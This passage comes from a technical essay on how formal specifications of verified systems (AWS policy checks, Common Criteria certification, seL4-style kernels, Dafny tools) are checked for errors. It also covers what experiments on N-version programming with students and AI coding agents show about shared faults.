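| Any other | Denied | Allowed | Denied |

It then looks for the shortest useful summary, which here has three findings: access from network A, access by organisation 2, and access by organisation 1 from network B. The second finding is slightly too broad, because the policy denies organisation 2 when it uses network B. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues allow findings to be too broad in this way, but together the findings must cover everyone who has access. A customer who is happy with all three findings can therefore be happy with the policy.

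This leaves the judgement about intent to the customer, who knows what was intended, and asks for it in terms the customer can understand. But it covers only the customer's policy. The findings are right only if Zelkova's formulas describe the engine correctly, which customers can't check by reading the engine's code because it is closed. They also have to trust AWS's report of the 10¹⁵ comparisons.

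Some outsiders have written their own formal versions of the language. Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023), in *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*, describe one that the software company Stedi built to show that its employees can't read customers' data. The speakers in the conference talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* used the 2018 paper to build a simplified version of Zelkova, because some customers can't use the original directly. These outsiders can check their formulas against the live system, since anyone with an AWS account can write a policy, send a request and see whether AWS allows it. Each check covers only one request.

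## An outside evaluator as the judge: Common Criteria

AWS's customers have to take the company's word that its two engines agreed. Outsiders do the checking under *Common Criteria*, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The developer may still write the specification, but an accredited laboratory examines it together with the product, and a government body decides whether to issue a certificate. Agencies from twelve countries, including the US National Security Agency (NSA), contributed to Common Criteria (2022).

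The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1, the laboratory tests the product and reads its manuals, and needs no help from the developer. EAL4 is the highest level that a company can probably afford to reach with an existing product. Only EAL6 and EAL7 require a formal model, and according to the standard, EAL7 is practical only for products with narrow security functions. A plus sign, as in EAL6+, means the developer has met extra requirements.

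### From the security target to the code

An evaluation at the upper levels involves a chain of descriptions:

- The *security target* describes the threats to the product and its security objectives.
- The *security functional requirements*, which are part of the target, state what the product must do, for example that only an administrator may delete the log.
- The *formal security policy model* expresses some or all of these requirements in mathematics.
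- The *functional specification* describes every interface to the product's security functions.
- The *design* divides the product into subsystems and modules.
- The code implements the design.

Common Criteria (2012), from version 3.1 of the standard, sets out how precise these descriptions must be. In a functional specification, the developer must explain what a parameter represents, such as the number of users currently logged in, and not just that it is an integer. A *semiformal* description differs from ordinary prose only in its presentation, for example by using a glossary and a standard template. A formal one uses a mathematical notation with its own rules of proof.

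The two highest levels treat the links between the descriptions differently.

| Link | EAL6 | EAL7 |
|---|---|---|
| Security objectives to requirements | Argued | Argued |
| Requirements to formal model | Argued | Argued |
| The model never reaches an insecure state | Proved | Proved |
| Model to functional specification | Argued in semiformal style | Proved for the formal part, argued for the rest |
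| Functional specification to design | Mapped | Proved for subsystems, mapped for modules |
| Design to code | Mapped | Mapped |

A mapping shows which part of one description corresponds to which part of another, and the laboratory inspects it. At both levels, the mapping to the code must cover all the code that implements the security functions. The laboratory has access to all that code but is not expected to read every line, which the standard describes as "likely impractical in almost all cases". The standard therefore requires no proof about the code, even at EAL7.

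### A small security policy model

The model has to define what a secure state is and come with a formal proof that the product can never reach any other kind. Take an archive in which every file has a secrecy level and every user has a clearance. Both are numbers, and higher numbers are for more sensitive material. A state consists of these numbers and a record of who has which file open. It is secure if

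clearance(u) ≥ level(f), for every user u who has file f open

There are three operations:

- Open(u, f): if clearance(u) ≥ level(f), user u opens file f.
- Close(u, f): user u closes file f.
- Relabel(f, n): the level of file f becomes n.

At the start nobody has a file open, so the state is secure. Open adds only permitted readers, and Close only removes readers, so both keep a secure state secure. The proof fails for Relabel. If Ann has clearance 1 and is reading a level-1 file, raising the file to level 2 leaves her reading a file she should not see. The developer can fix this by making Relabel first close the file for everyone whose clearance is below n. All three operations then keep a secure state secure, so by induction the archive can never reach an insecure state.

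The model is still too weak, because it doesn't restrict who may relabel a file. Anybody could lower every file to level 0 and read the whole archive, and every state would count as secure. In the 1980s the computer scientist John McLean raised this objection to the best-known security policy model, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula had developed for the US Air Force in the 1970s. Their model has a similar rule for reading, and another that stops people from copying secrets into less secret files. McLean described a system that satisfied the definition of a secure state but moved everything to the lowest level whenever anyone asked for access.

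### Who decides what "secure" means

A developer can take the policy from a classic model such as Bell and LaPadula's, or from a *protection profile*, a published set of requirements for one type of product. A profile works somewhat like the C standard does for CompCert, since an evaluator can point to it when the developer's requirements fall short. Without a profile, the developer chooses the requirements. According to Common Criteria (2012), the standard has "no fixed definition" of security, so "security" means whatever the security functional requirements claim.

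In version 3.1, the developer also chose which policies to model, by filling in a blank in the rule for formal models. DCSSI's *Target of Evaluation's Security Policies Formal Modelling* (2008), a note from the French certification body, points out that evaluators had no criterion for criticising the developer's list. A developer could therefore model one policy that was easy to prove and leave out the rest.

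France asked its laboratories to criticise the list anyway. The evaluator writes an ideal list of properties for the product and compares it with what the developer modelled, and the developer has to justify any difference. If they cannot agree, the certification body decides. It may accept less than the ideal if less was accepted in earlier evaluations, or for economic reasons if the developer promises to do better next time. This does provide a check on a self-written specification, but the standard depends partly on what the industry has achieved so far.

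According to *Formal methods* (2025) by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, the 2022 edition requires a formal model of all the product's security functions. ENISA reports that this has been difficult for complex products because of the work involved in modelling, proof and evaluation. During the transition from version 3.1, European developers may therefore model only the parts "meaningful for assurance purposes", so somebody again has to judge which parts those are.

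The standard's wording is not settled either. An official list of corrections, Common Criteria (2025), renames the requirement from "security policy modelling" to "formal TSF model", where TSF stands for the product's security functionality. Yet the corrected text still refers to modelling "selected" requirements, and the description of EAL6 mentions a model of "select" policies.

### What the evaluators do with a model

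DCSSI's note gives the most detailed account of the work. The developer hands over the model, the proof and a document explaining both. The evaluators then:

- search the scientific literature for known pitfalls in the method and tools, such as ways to introduce a paradox;
- run the proof again with the developer's tools, and check any proofs on paper by hand;
- examine every assumption that the proof uses without proving it, and whether the assumptions are consistent with each other;
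- look for security requirements outside the model that conflict with it;
- check that every restriction in the model also appears in the functional specification.

Several of these steps address problems that other projects had. The seL4 team, for example, had to explain to a forum user why its specification did not contradict itself, which a French evaluator would also have asked. Rerunning a proof is not always a reliable check, since IronFleet's package could report success even if its prover had never started.

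### INTEGRITY-178B

The best-known certificate for a formally modelled operating system belongs to INTEGRITY-178B, a commercial system from the American company Green Hills Software. It is a *separation kernel*, which divides a computer into partitions and controls all communication between them. Richards explains that such a kernel rations memory and processor time so that a failing program cannot make another miss a deadline.

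The security requirements for Green Hills's operating system did not come from the company alone. Green Hills Software (2005) describes an evaluation at EAL6+ against the Separation Kernel Protection Profile, a US government document. No operating system had previously gone beyond EAL5+. A second announcement, Green Hills Software (2005), names the other participants. Rockwell Collins did the formal work under a contract from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, with money from the F-35 and other military aircraft programmes. Green Hills selected SAIC as the evaluation laboratory.

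Richards (2010), in *Modeling and Security Analysis of a Commercial Real-Time Operating System Kernel*, summarises the model and the proof. The central property is a version of the GWV theorem, named after its creators Greve, Wilding and Vanfleet. Roughly, for any block of memory b:

if two states agree on which partition is running, on b, and on every block that the policy allows to affect b, then they still agree on b after the next step.

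A block's new contents can therefore depend only on permitted sources, much as in seL4's later theorem about secrets. Richards generalised the theorem to describe separation in a dynamic system.

The proof establishes less about the code than some of the publicity suggested. Kleidermacher of Green Hills told VITA Technologies in an interview that "every line of kernel code has been mathematically analyzed". But EAL6 doesn't require a proof about the code, and Klein and colleagues point out that the profile covers only data separation, a weaker property than full functional correctness. They make a similar point about a certified embedded device with a 3,000-line separation kernel. Its developers also proved data separation, but without a machine-checked proof about the C code.

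The certificate covered one version of INTEGRITY-178B running on one type of circuit board with a particular PowerPC processor. sec-certs' *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008) lists it as valid from September 2008 to July 2012 and records a 2009 addition for a processor board in the F-35. Green Hills Software (2011) announced a second certificate under the same profile.

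The NSA withdrew the profile in 2011, on the grounds that a kernel's conformance did not by itself give enough confidence in the larger system around it. A perfectly separated kernel can still run a badly configured system, and a customer who has to protect classified data needs the whole system to be secure, so the withdrawal was not a criticism of the proof.

Developers can prove more than the standard requires. ProvenCore, a microkernel from the French company Prove & Run, later earned EAL7 certification. Its developers used a chain of refinements, from an abstract model to a detailed one, to prove that programs running on it stay isolated from each other.

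### The price of a certificate

Klein and colleagues doubt that certification is good value. They cite an industry rule of thumb that certification at EAL6 costs $10,000 per line of code. For seL4's 8,700 lines, that comes to $87 million, which they say would buy "far less assurance" than their proof.

The kernel's developers spent about 22 person-years on the kernel and its proofs. At that level of effort, a total of $87 million would mean nearly $4 million per person-year. They estimated that doing the same for a new kernel would take only eight person-years, twice what a standard cost model predicts for building such a kernel with no assurance.

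A rule of thumb is weak evidence, and Klein and colleagues don't say where this one comes from. But even if its figure is ten times too high, the seL4 work cost no more than certification would have, as long as a person-year cost less than about $390,000. Their criticism seems right on the narrow question of whether the code does what the specification requires, because they proved that it does, while Common Criteria leaves this to inspection.

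The comparison is less fair on everything else. An EAL6 certificate also pays for checks that no proof about code includes:

- Evaluators look for ways to attack the product, assuming highly capable attackers.
- They read the manuals for instructions that could lead a careful user to set the product up insecurely.
- They examine how the developer protects the product from tampering during development and delivery, and normally visit the development sites.
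- They confirm that the person who accepts a change into the product is not the person who wrote it.
- They review the developer's explanation of how the product starts up securely, a stage that seL4's proofs leave out.

Products assembled from parts, such as a smart card whose chip and software come from different companies, need further checks. *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), by the evaluation laboratory atsec, mentions a check that the evaluated version of one component was installed in the evaluated version of the other.

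These checks depend on human judgement, and some cover only the time of the evaluation. For example, the developer's security measures must be in place then, but the standard does not require the developer to promise to keep them. The checks still matter to a customer, because a proof about the right code is not much use if somebody has swapped the code during delivery. Certification and code proof cover different risks, so a buyer with enough at stake would want both.

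### Errors in the models

Evaluators have found faults in formal work. Mondex, a smart card that held electronic money, is an early example. In 1999 it reached E6, the top level of ITSEC, a European forerunner of Common Criteria. The developers had specified the card in a mathematical notation called Z and proved by hand that no transfer could create money or lose track of it. Their proof exposed a flaw in a secondary protocol, which they corrected. The evaluators then found that the proof relied on an unproved assumption.

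That was a gap in the proof. There is much less evidence that evaluators catch mistakes in what a specification requires. DCSSI wanted laboratories to report on a model as early as possible because it expected several changes to follow, which suggests that evaluators often objected to something. But DCSSI doesn't say how many objections concerned the policy itself rather than missing explanations.

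Outsiders can't easily find out, because the laboratory's detailed report normally stays with the developer and the certification body, and the public gets a summary. The developer also usually chooses and pays the laboratory, as Green Hills did, so a laboratory that objects too often may lose business. The government body is there to counter this pressure. Fonseca and colleagues had no official standing when they examined IronRSL's specification, but they could publish the gap they found, and anyone can check it against the same files.

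## How often these specifications are wrong, and what finds the errors

Almost every project described so far relies on somebody reading the specification. Goldweber and colleagues think reading alone is not enough. They argue that developers should test a specification much as they test code, and they built IronSpec, a tool for Dafny that supports this in three ways.

### Three ways to test a specification

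The quickest method is an automatic *sanity check*, which examines the inputs and outputs that a specification refers to, without running the verifier. It raises a serious warning if the conditions on the result don't involve the input at all, or if they leave the whole output unrestricted. The one-condition sorting specification triggers this warning because its condition doesn't involve the input list. A milder warning means that the conditions cover only part of the output, which may be deliberate.

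Developers can also write small proofs about chosen cases. For the same faulty sorting specification, they might pick the input [42, 1, 500] and the output [42, 500], and ask Dafny to prove that the specification rejects this pair. Dafny can't, but a failed proof may only mean that Dafny needs more help. They therefore ask it to prove that the specification accepts the pair. This proof succeeds, which confirms the error. Developers can use this method before writing any code. Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 such proofs for practice specifications with planted errors, and the proofs exposed every error. Dafny completed 49 of the proofs unaided, and the others needed fewer than two extra lines on average.

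The last technique, *mutation*, needs finished code and a finished proof. Fonseca and colleagues' toolkit damaged the code and kept the specification, whereas IronSpec keeps the code and makes small changes to the specification. Suppose a routine hands out numbered tickets. If the last ticket was n, it returns n + 1, but the specification carelessly requires only

result ≥ n

IronSpec might change ≥ to >. The code still meets this stricter condition, which rules out only a result of n, so the tool has found a result that the original specification allows but the code never returns. The developer then has to decide whether handing out the same ticket twice is acceptable.

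IronSpec discards changes that make the specification vacuous, and changes that loosen it, since the code is certain to meet a looser specification too. It then reruns the whole proof for each remaining change, which can be slow. One part of the largest specifications took 162 minutes on a cluster of 21 servers.

### Ten errors in six verified systems

Goldweber and colleagues tried IronSpec on 14 specifications. Eight were small examples with deliberate errors, and six came from real open-source systems that other people had verified. Goldweber's team found ten errors in these six, at least one in each, and the systems' developers confirmed them all.

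| System | Errors | What gave the first hint |
|---|---|---|
| TrueSat, a solver for logical formulas | 2 | Sanity check |
| Specification of the Ethereum 2.0 blockchain | 1 | Sanity check |
| AWS Encryption SDK | 2 | Sanity check |
| QBFT, a protocol for agreeing on a blockchain's next block | 3 | Proofs about chosen cases |
| Distributed Validator, which shares one Ethereum participant's duties among several machines | 1 | Mutation |
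| daisy-nfsd, a file server | 1 | Mutation |

The AWS library encrypts and decrypts data, and developers use its Dafny version as a reference for versions in other languages. Its encryption method returns a complicated data structure, but the specification restricted only some of the structure's fields. Smaller methods had their own conditions, but these didn't carry over to the main method. As a result, a method that always returned a single zero byte as the ciphertext could pass verification. The specification for decryption had the same gap. The library's code appeared to be correct.

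The errors in QBFT are harder to spot because they hid each other. The protocol has to work even if some participants are malicious, so its specification includes a model of what an attacker can do. Honest participants approve a block by signing it with a *commit seal*, and a block becomes final when it has enough seals. The specification had three errors:

- An attacker could copy seals out of some kinds of message but not others. This was too strong, because a real attacker can copy anything it receives.
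- An attacker could put honest participants' seals into a proposal without ever having received them. This was too weak, because it amounts to forging signatures.
- The function that creates a new block had so few conditions that even an honest participant could send out a proposal that already had all the seals it needed. This was too weak as well.

A forged seal in a proposal was harmless as long as the attacker couldn't copy it into the message that makes a block final. When Goldweber and colleagues corrected only the first error, the safety proof failed, and they constructed a run in which the protocol violated its main guarantee.

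This case also shows a limit to the rule that a proof will fail if the specification is too strong. The rule applies to requirements on the system, but restricting what an attacker may do makes the proof easier, just as the sorting routine became easy to verify when callers could pass only sorted lists.

In both QBFT and Distributed Validator, no change to the main safety property survived. The surviving changes were all in the description of the environment, such as the attacker and the network. Readers may well give these assumptions less attention than the safety property.

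IronSpec makes reading a specification more effective, but it also produces false alarms, so a person still has to judge each hint. Of the 61 changes that survived across all the specifications, 13 pointed to looseness that was intended. Goldweber and colleagues spent most of their manual effort understanding the systems well enough to judge the hints. They were not experts on the file server, but they took one or two hours to find its error, which would have let a server answer every request of certain kinds with an error message. For the two large blockchain protocols, writing a full set of small proofs took up to several days.

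### Loose or wrong?

A sanity check or a surviving mutation is only a hint. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, wanted evidence that anyone could check by machine, so they defined strength without referring to the author's intentions. Let P be the condition on a method's input and Q the condition relating input to output. For each input x that satisfies P, the specification allows the outputs

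A(x) = {y : Q(x, y)}

The specification is *strong* if A(x) has exactly one member for every permitted x, and *weak* if A(x) has more than one member for some permitted x. It is *vacuous* if P permits no input, and *infeasible* if some permitted input has no acceptable output.

The DafnyCert tool certifies that a specification is strong by generating a short program that calls the method twice on the same input. Dafny must then prove that the two results are equal. Dafny checks calls using only the method's specification, not its code, so the proof can succeed only if the specification determines the result.

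A certificate of weakness consists of a second implementation, which Dafny also verifies, and an input on which it and the original give different results. One method is supposed to calculate how many rungs must be added to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. DafnyCert replaced the method with one that always returns 0, and the replacement passed verification. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

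Silva and colleagues obtained certificates for all 3,910 methods in their collection. The tool produced 3,570 of them automatically. An AI agent completed another 336 for about $90, and the researchers did the last four by hand. Nobody has to trust the agent, because a separate program and Dafny check every certificate.

The methods came from two benchmarks whose specifications were already labelled. In the larger one, an AI model had written the specifications, and the labels depended on how it had produced them. Among files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong (70 per cent) were weak. In the smaller benchmark, which people had labelled, 19 of the 185 specifications labelled strong (10 per cent) were weak.

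Silva and colleagues warn that these small programming exercises are not industrial code. The choice of methods probably also inflates the 70 per cent figure, because the researchers had to leave out 2,612 methods that Dafny couldn't verify, and a specification that requires little is easier to verify than one that requires a lot. The figure for human labels is more informative about careful reading, since those annotators judged specifications one at a time against short descriptions and still missed ambiguities.

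A specification can be weak by this definition without being too weak. The definition would classify seL4's original scheduler specification as weak, although its developers left the choice of thread open on purpose. A strong specification can also be incorrect. One in the human-labelled benchmark allowed exactly one output for each input, but that output was wrong for the task.

A certificate of weakness is still useful because it gives people two concrete results to judge. Anyone can see that 0 is the wrong number of rungs for the tall ladder. If the two results were "thread A runs" and "thread B runs", seL4's designers could reply that they meant to allow both. Showing someone the results separates deliberate looseness from error much better than asking whether a formula looks complete, but only if that person knows what the system is for.

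### Bringing in the intended behaviour

Other methods start from a record of what people want, the simplest being a set of inputs with their correct outputs. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) uses each pair to check that the specification permits the input, accepts the correct output and rejects every other output. Since nobody can try every other output, a program tries random ones and slightly altered versions of the correct one.

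Their example is a method that decides whether a list is a sorted list that someone has rotated, such as [4, 1, 2, 3]. A draft specification required

result = true ⇒ the list is a rotated sorted list

For the list [1, 2, 3], the correct result is true. The random test tried false, and the specification accepted it, because the condition applies only when the result is true. A method that always returned false could therefore pass verification. Replacing ⇒ with ⇔ removes the error.

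Feng and colleagues then tested the reference specifications in VERINA and CLEVER, two benchmarks that researchers use to measure how well AI systems write verified programs. Random testing flagged 31 of the 350 problems, though one of those faults was in a program rather than a specification. Comparing specifications using an AI prover exposed three more, bringing the total to 34, about a tenth of the problems. The benchmarks' creators accepted 33 of these, and the last was still under review. In VERINA, testing took nine minutes on a laptop to find 13 faulty problems, while the prover took about eight hours.

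Testing of this kind assumes that every input has a single correct output, so it would also flag specifications that deliberately allow more than one. It can also miss needless restrictions. Three specifications generated by Feng and colleagues' own system were too strict in rare cases, for example because they applied the input's limits to the output. The tests passed because the test cases happened to respect those limits.

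A written requirement is another record of what people want. Amster, Baker and colleagues built a tool around it, which they describe in *claimcheck* (2026). The obvious approach is to show an AI model both the requirement and the specification and ask whether they agree. Amster and colleagues suspected that a model that had just read "sort a list" would expect to find sorting in the formula. They therefore use two models:

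1. One model translates the specification into plain English without seeing the requirement.
2. The other compares this translation with the requirement, without seeing the specification.

In one test, the requirement was to remove the first element of an array, but the specification required the result to equal the elements from position 0 up to, but not including, the last position. The first model described this as every element except the last, and the second model detected that the wrong element was missing.

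Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requirement and formal statement. Many benchmarks create faulty pairs by damaging correct ones, so a model can score well just by noticing signs of editing. To prevent this, the researchers reworded the statements in about a third of the pairs without changing their meaning. The score was the average of the percentage of faithful pairs accepted and the percentage of faulty pairs rejected. A single model shown both texts scored between 80 and 84 per cent, depending on the formal language, or between 83 and 89 when given the same guidance as claimcheck's second model. The two-step method scored between 88 and 93. As the researchers had expected, letting the translating model see the requirement made the results worse.

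The gain may not last, because when a stronger model was the judge and could also see the specification, the result was within about a point of what that model achieved alone with the same guidance. Only 362 of the pairs concern programs, all based on 62 textbook examples, and the rest are mathematics competition problems.

Projects that wrote their own top-level specifications often have no separate requirement to compare with the translation. Someone could still check the translation against their own understanding, much as Joshua Rowe corrected drafts of the Cosmos DB specification. But if the requirement exists only in an engineer's head, that engineer has to make the comparison.

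### What each method finds

*AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares reading and proof most directly. The researchers used AI models to write Lean specifications for programming exercises. Each exercise had two versions of the condition on the output, one that states what a correct answer is and one that a computer can run on test cases. They tried to prove that the two versions agree. Separately, one researcher read 300 of the exercises against their descriptions, without AI help.

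These 300 exercises contained 14 specification errors. Reading alone found nine, proof alone found two, and both methods found the other three. In the nine that only reading found, the proof had succeeded because both versions contained the same misunderstanding.

One of the two errors that the reader missed was a matter of grouping. The specification had the form

for every i, i < n → A ↔ B

A person would probably take this to mean that A and B must agree for every i below n. Lean instead groups i < n → A together and requires that implication to agree with B, so the specification rejected every output, although it looked right.

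Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, found the same sort of error in the checks for s2n-tls, an encryption library. One check was supposed to confirm that a high byte and a low byte combine to give a certain value:

(hi << 8) | lo == value

C evaluates the comparison first, so the check passes for any value whose high byte is not zero. Experienced programmers can easily miss this, but a single test with a wrong value would expose it.

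In the full set of 3,037 exercises, proof attempts also exposed errors in 31 that had already passed both the tests and a review by AI models. Proof attempts are especially good at finding requirements that are impossible to meet. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build verified software, accepts a formal proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy, because the benchmark's curators can miss such errors in review, and the errors may appear only when an agent attempts the proof.

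| Method | Finds | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Misunderstandings of the task | Missing conditions, and formulas that the computer groups differently |
| Tests with known answers | Wrong outputs that the specification accepts | Needless restrictions, and faults in rare cases |
| Mutation | Places where the code does more than the specification requires | Errors that the code shares |
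| Proofs that use the specification | Contradictions, impossible requirements and violations of the property in question | Anything the property doesn't concern |
| Translation back into English | Differences from a written requirement | Mistakes in the requirement itself |

Different methods find different errors. Mutation would have missed the leak through process numbers in CertiKOS, because the code followed the same rule as the specification. A test with known answers would probably have missed it too, since each number was the one the designers expected. A proof about secrecy exposed the leak, but such a proof would not reveal that a specification lets a file server answer every request with an error.

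An AI model can help check specifications, but it also makes mistakes. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes an exercise that asked for pairs of numbers with no common factor. A model's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6. Amster and colleagues report that, in the same work, an AI judge missed a quarter of the faulty specifications that running them on test cases caught.

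The evidence therefore goes against relying on careful reading alone. It doesn't support replacing reading either, because reading found 12 of the 14 errors in the only study that counted what both reading and other methods found. A project that can make only one addition should probably start with the sanity check and a few cases with known answers, which take little effort and would have exposed the fault in the AWS encryption library.

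### Why there is no overall error rate

No study gives an error rate for the top-level specifications of deployed systems. The nearest is Kolyakov and colleagues' study of 24 open-source projects that use *bounded model checking*, which checks a piece of code on all inputs and executions up to a set limit. For each check, engineers write a program, typically about seven lines long, that calls a function and states what should be true afterwards. The researchers found mistakes in 35 of 2,005 such programs, or 1.7 per cent, spread over ten projects.

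Eight of the 35 intended to check that a function had left some data unchanged, but compared the data with itself. In another, the programmer wanted to pick out two special addresses, A and B, and wrote a condition equivalent to

address ≠ A or address ≠ B

Every address satisfies this, since none can equal both. The condition therefore treated all addresses as special, so the check for ordinary addresses covered no inputs and passed.

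The true share is probably higher than 1.7 per cent. An AI model flagged suspicious statements while sorting them into categories, and a researcher confirmed them, so the count includes only mistakes visible in what the engineers wrote, not properties they forgot to write. The statements also cover only single functions, and most are much simpler than a specification of a kernel or a database.

The figures for whole systems are even harder to generalise. Goldweber and colleagues found errors in all six real systems they examined. This suggests that such errors are common, though they chose the systems themselves, all six used Dafny, and three were connected with Ethereum. The benchmark figures of around a tenth come from short exercises. A specification with thousands of lines has many more places for errors, though its authors may also spend years on it.

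Counting errors requires a way to decide what is an error, and for a self-written specification that usually means asking the people who wrote it. IronRSL's developers, for example, did not accept that leaving out exactly-once behaviour was a mistake. AWS could count the errors in its policy specification only because it had decided in advance that the old engine was correct.

Even a reliable rate of specification errors would not measure how often verified systems fail. In all five cases that the sanity check exposed, the code appeared correct despite the faulty specification. But if a later change to the code introduces a fault that a weak specification allows, verification will not catch it.

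## Whether a specification drawn from a system can catch that system's errors

Several of these top-level specifications came partly from the systems they describe. The seL4 team took the structure of its specification from a prototype, and AWS worked out the rules of its policy language from the engine that already enforced them. One view is that a specification copied from code can only repeat the code's mistakes. The opposing view is that describing a system again in more abstract terms exposes mistakes, even when the same people write both descriptions.

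Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, give an example that supports the first view. A rhombus of order 1 is a single cell, and each larger rhombus adds every cell that shares a side with the previous one. A program has to count the cells in a rhombus of order n. The researchers showed an AI model only the code, which was correct, and asked for a formal specification. The model wrote

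result = 2n(n − 1) + 1

and the verifier proved it at once, because the code contains the same formula. Suppose the programmer had typed 2n(n + 1) + 1 by mistake. A specification copied from that code would contain the same mistake, and the proof would go through just as quickly, although the program would find five cells in a rhombus of order 1.

When the model also saw the requirement, it defined the count step by step:

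cells(1) = 1, and cells(n) = cells(n − 1) + 4(n − 1) for n ≥ 2

The faulty program could not meet this definition, but the verifier couldn't prove that the correct program met it, because that proof needs induction.

Howard and colleagues' work at Microsoft supports the second view. The model checker found a serious bug only after the team changed the TLA+ specification to copy what the code did. This worked because the team took only the model of the system's behaviour from the code, not the safety property that the checker tested the model against.

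The AI agents in Cheng and colleagues' tool, Specula, also build their model from the code, but they look more widely for invariants, consulting protocol descriptions, documentation, tests, bug reports and the project's revision history. They have to cite evidence for each invariant. In etcd, a replicated store, they required every committed log entry to be in durable storage. MongoDB can be set to report an entry as committed once most servers hold it in memory, so there they required only that a server have the entry in its own log. They inferred this weaker rule from the revision that introduced the behaviour. That change was deliberate, so the stronger rule would have produced false alarms. If the change had been a mistake, the agents might still have based their rule on it.

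### Three kinds of error

The two views are partly about different errors. For example, a library's lending system might have a rule that a member can have at most five books on loan.

- A *slip* is a mistake in writing the code. The programmer knows the rule but lets a member borrow whenever loans ≤ 5, which allows a sixth book.
- An *inconsistency in the design* appears when steps that look sensible separately break the rule together. Two branches each see that a member has four loans, and both lend a book at the same moment.
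- A *misunderstanding* concerns what people want. The library meant reserved books to count towards the limit, but the programmer thought that only borrowed ones did.

### Twenty-seven programs from one requirement

Comparing two descriptions exposes a mistake only where they differ, so it matters how often people working separately make the same mistake. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this for *N-version programming*, in which several teams write programs for the same task and the system follows the majority. Hopes of very high reliability rested on the assumption that the programs would fail independently. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, for example, independent failures would coincide on only one input in a million.

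Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one requirements document. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. They received 15 worked examples, and each program then had to pass 200 random tests. The tests differed for each program so that they would not remove the same faults from all of them.

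Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs. They counted a failure if the program crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a heavily tested reference program. If program i fails on a share pᵢ of the inputs and the failures are independent, then

P(none fail) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fail) − P(exactly one fails)

At the measured failure rates, this predicts about 126 inputs on which at least two programs fail. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. These shared failures occurred even though six of the programs never failed and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs.

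Some of the faults were unrelated slips. One programmer wrote y[i] where the calculation needed y[j], and the program failed 1,297 times. The shared faults were usually subtler. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer because of rounding. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

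Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggest that compilers and tests catch the random slips, so the faults that remain are the shared ones.

The students who forgot the second angle had not misunderstood what the customer wanted. They knew they had to detect straight lines, and missed a case while working out how. A more abstract description can expose such an error even if the same person writes it. Apart from rounding, three points lie on a line exactly when

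(x₂ − x₁)(y₃ − y₁) = (x₃ − x₁)(y₂ − y₁)

and this formula has no second angle to forget.

The experiment is less informative about misunderstandings of what the customer wanted, because all the students worked from the same document. If that document had specified the wrong behavior, all 27 programs could have implemented it and agreed with each other.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual development process, a small problem and too little testing. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which they removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

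Nearly five years after the first paper, Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that the UCLA group had counted identical faults and had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Different faults can cause failures on the same input, as many did in the programs from their own experiment. Those programs failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment that published rates. They also said that UCLA's requirements spelled out many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

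This is one side's account of the dispute, but its main point seems right, since a vote fails when programs go wrong together, whatever the cause. According to Knight and Leveson, a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities also led its researchers to reject independence. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, including Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, published it in 1991 as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Butler and Finelli go further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

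A second program can still be useful. Knight and Leveson concluded only that it may help less than predicted by calculations that assume the programs fail independently.

### The same requirement, forty years later

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original requirements document to AI coding agents. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed all 200 tests. When these were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

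The most common shared fault was in the test for whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has radius 13. A faulty program would therefore report that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

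Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much this benefit depends on the programs having different authors. With groups of five programs, voting achieved only 44 per cent of the improvement expected under independence when the programs came from different AI models, and 24 per cent when they all came from the same one.

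By comparing programs written from the same requirements document, Ron and colleagues also found a gap in the document that the first experiment had missed. The document doesn't specify whether a program should measure an angle only up to 180 degrees or up to 360. The two readings are mathematically equivalent, but with the rounding that the document requires, they give different answers in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson had revised the document after an earlier study and believed that none of the shared faults came from it.

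### Specifications written with faulty code in view

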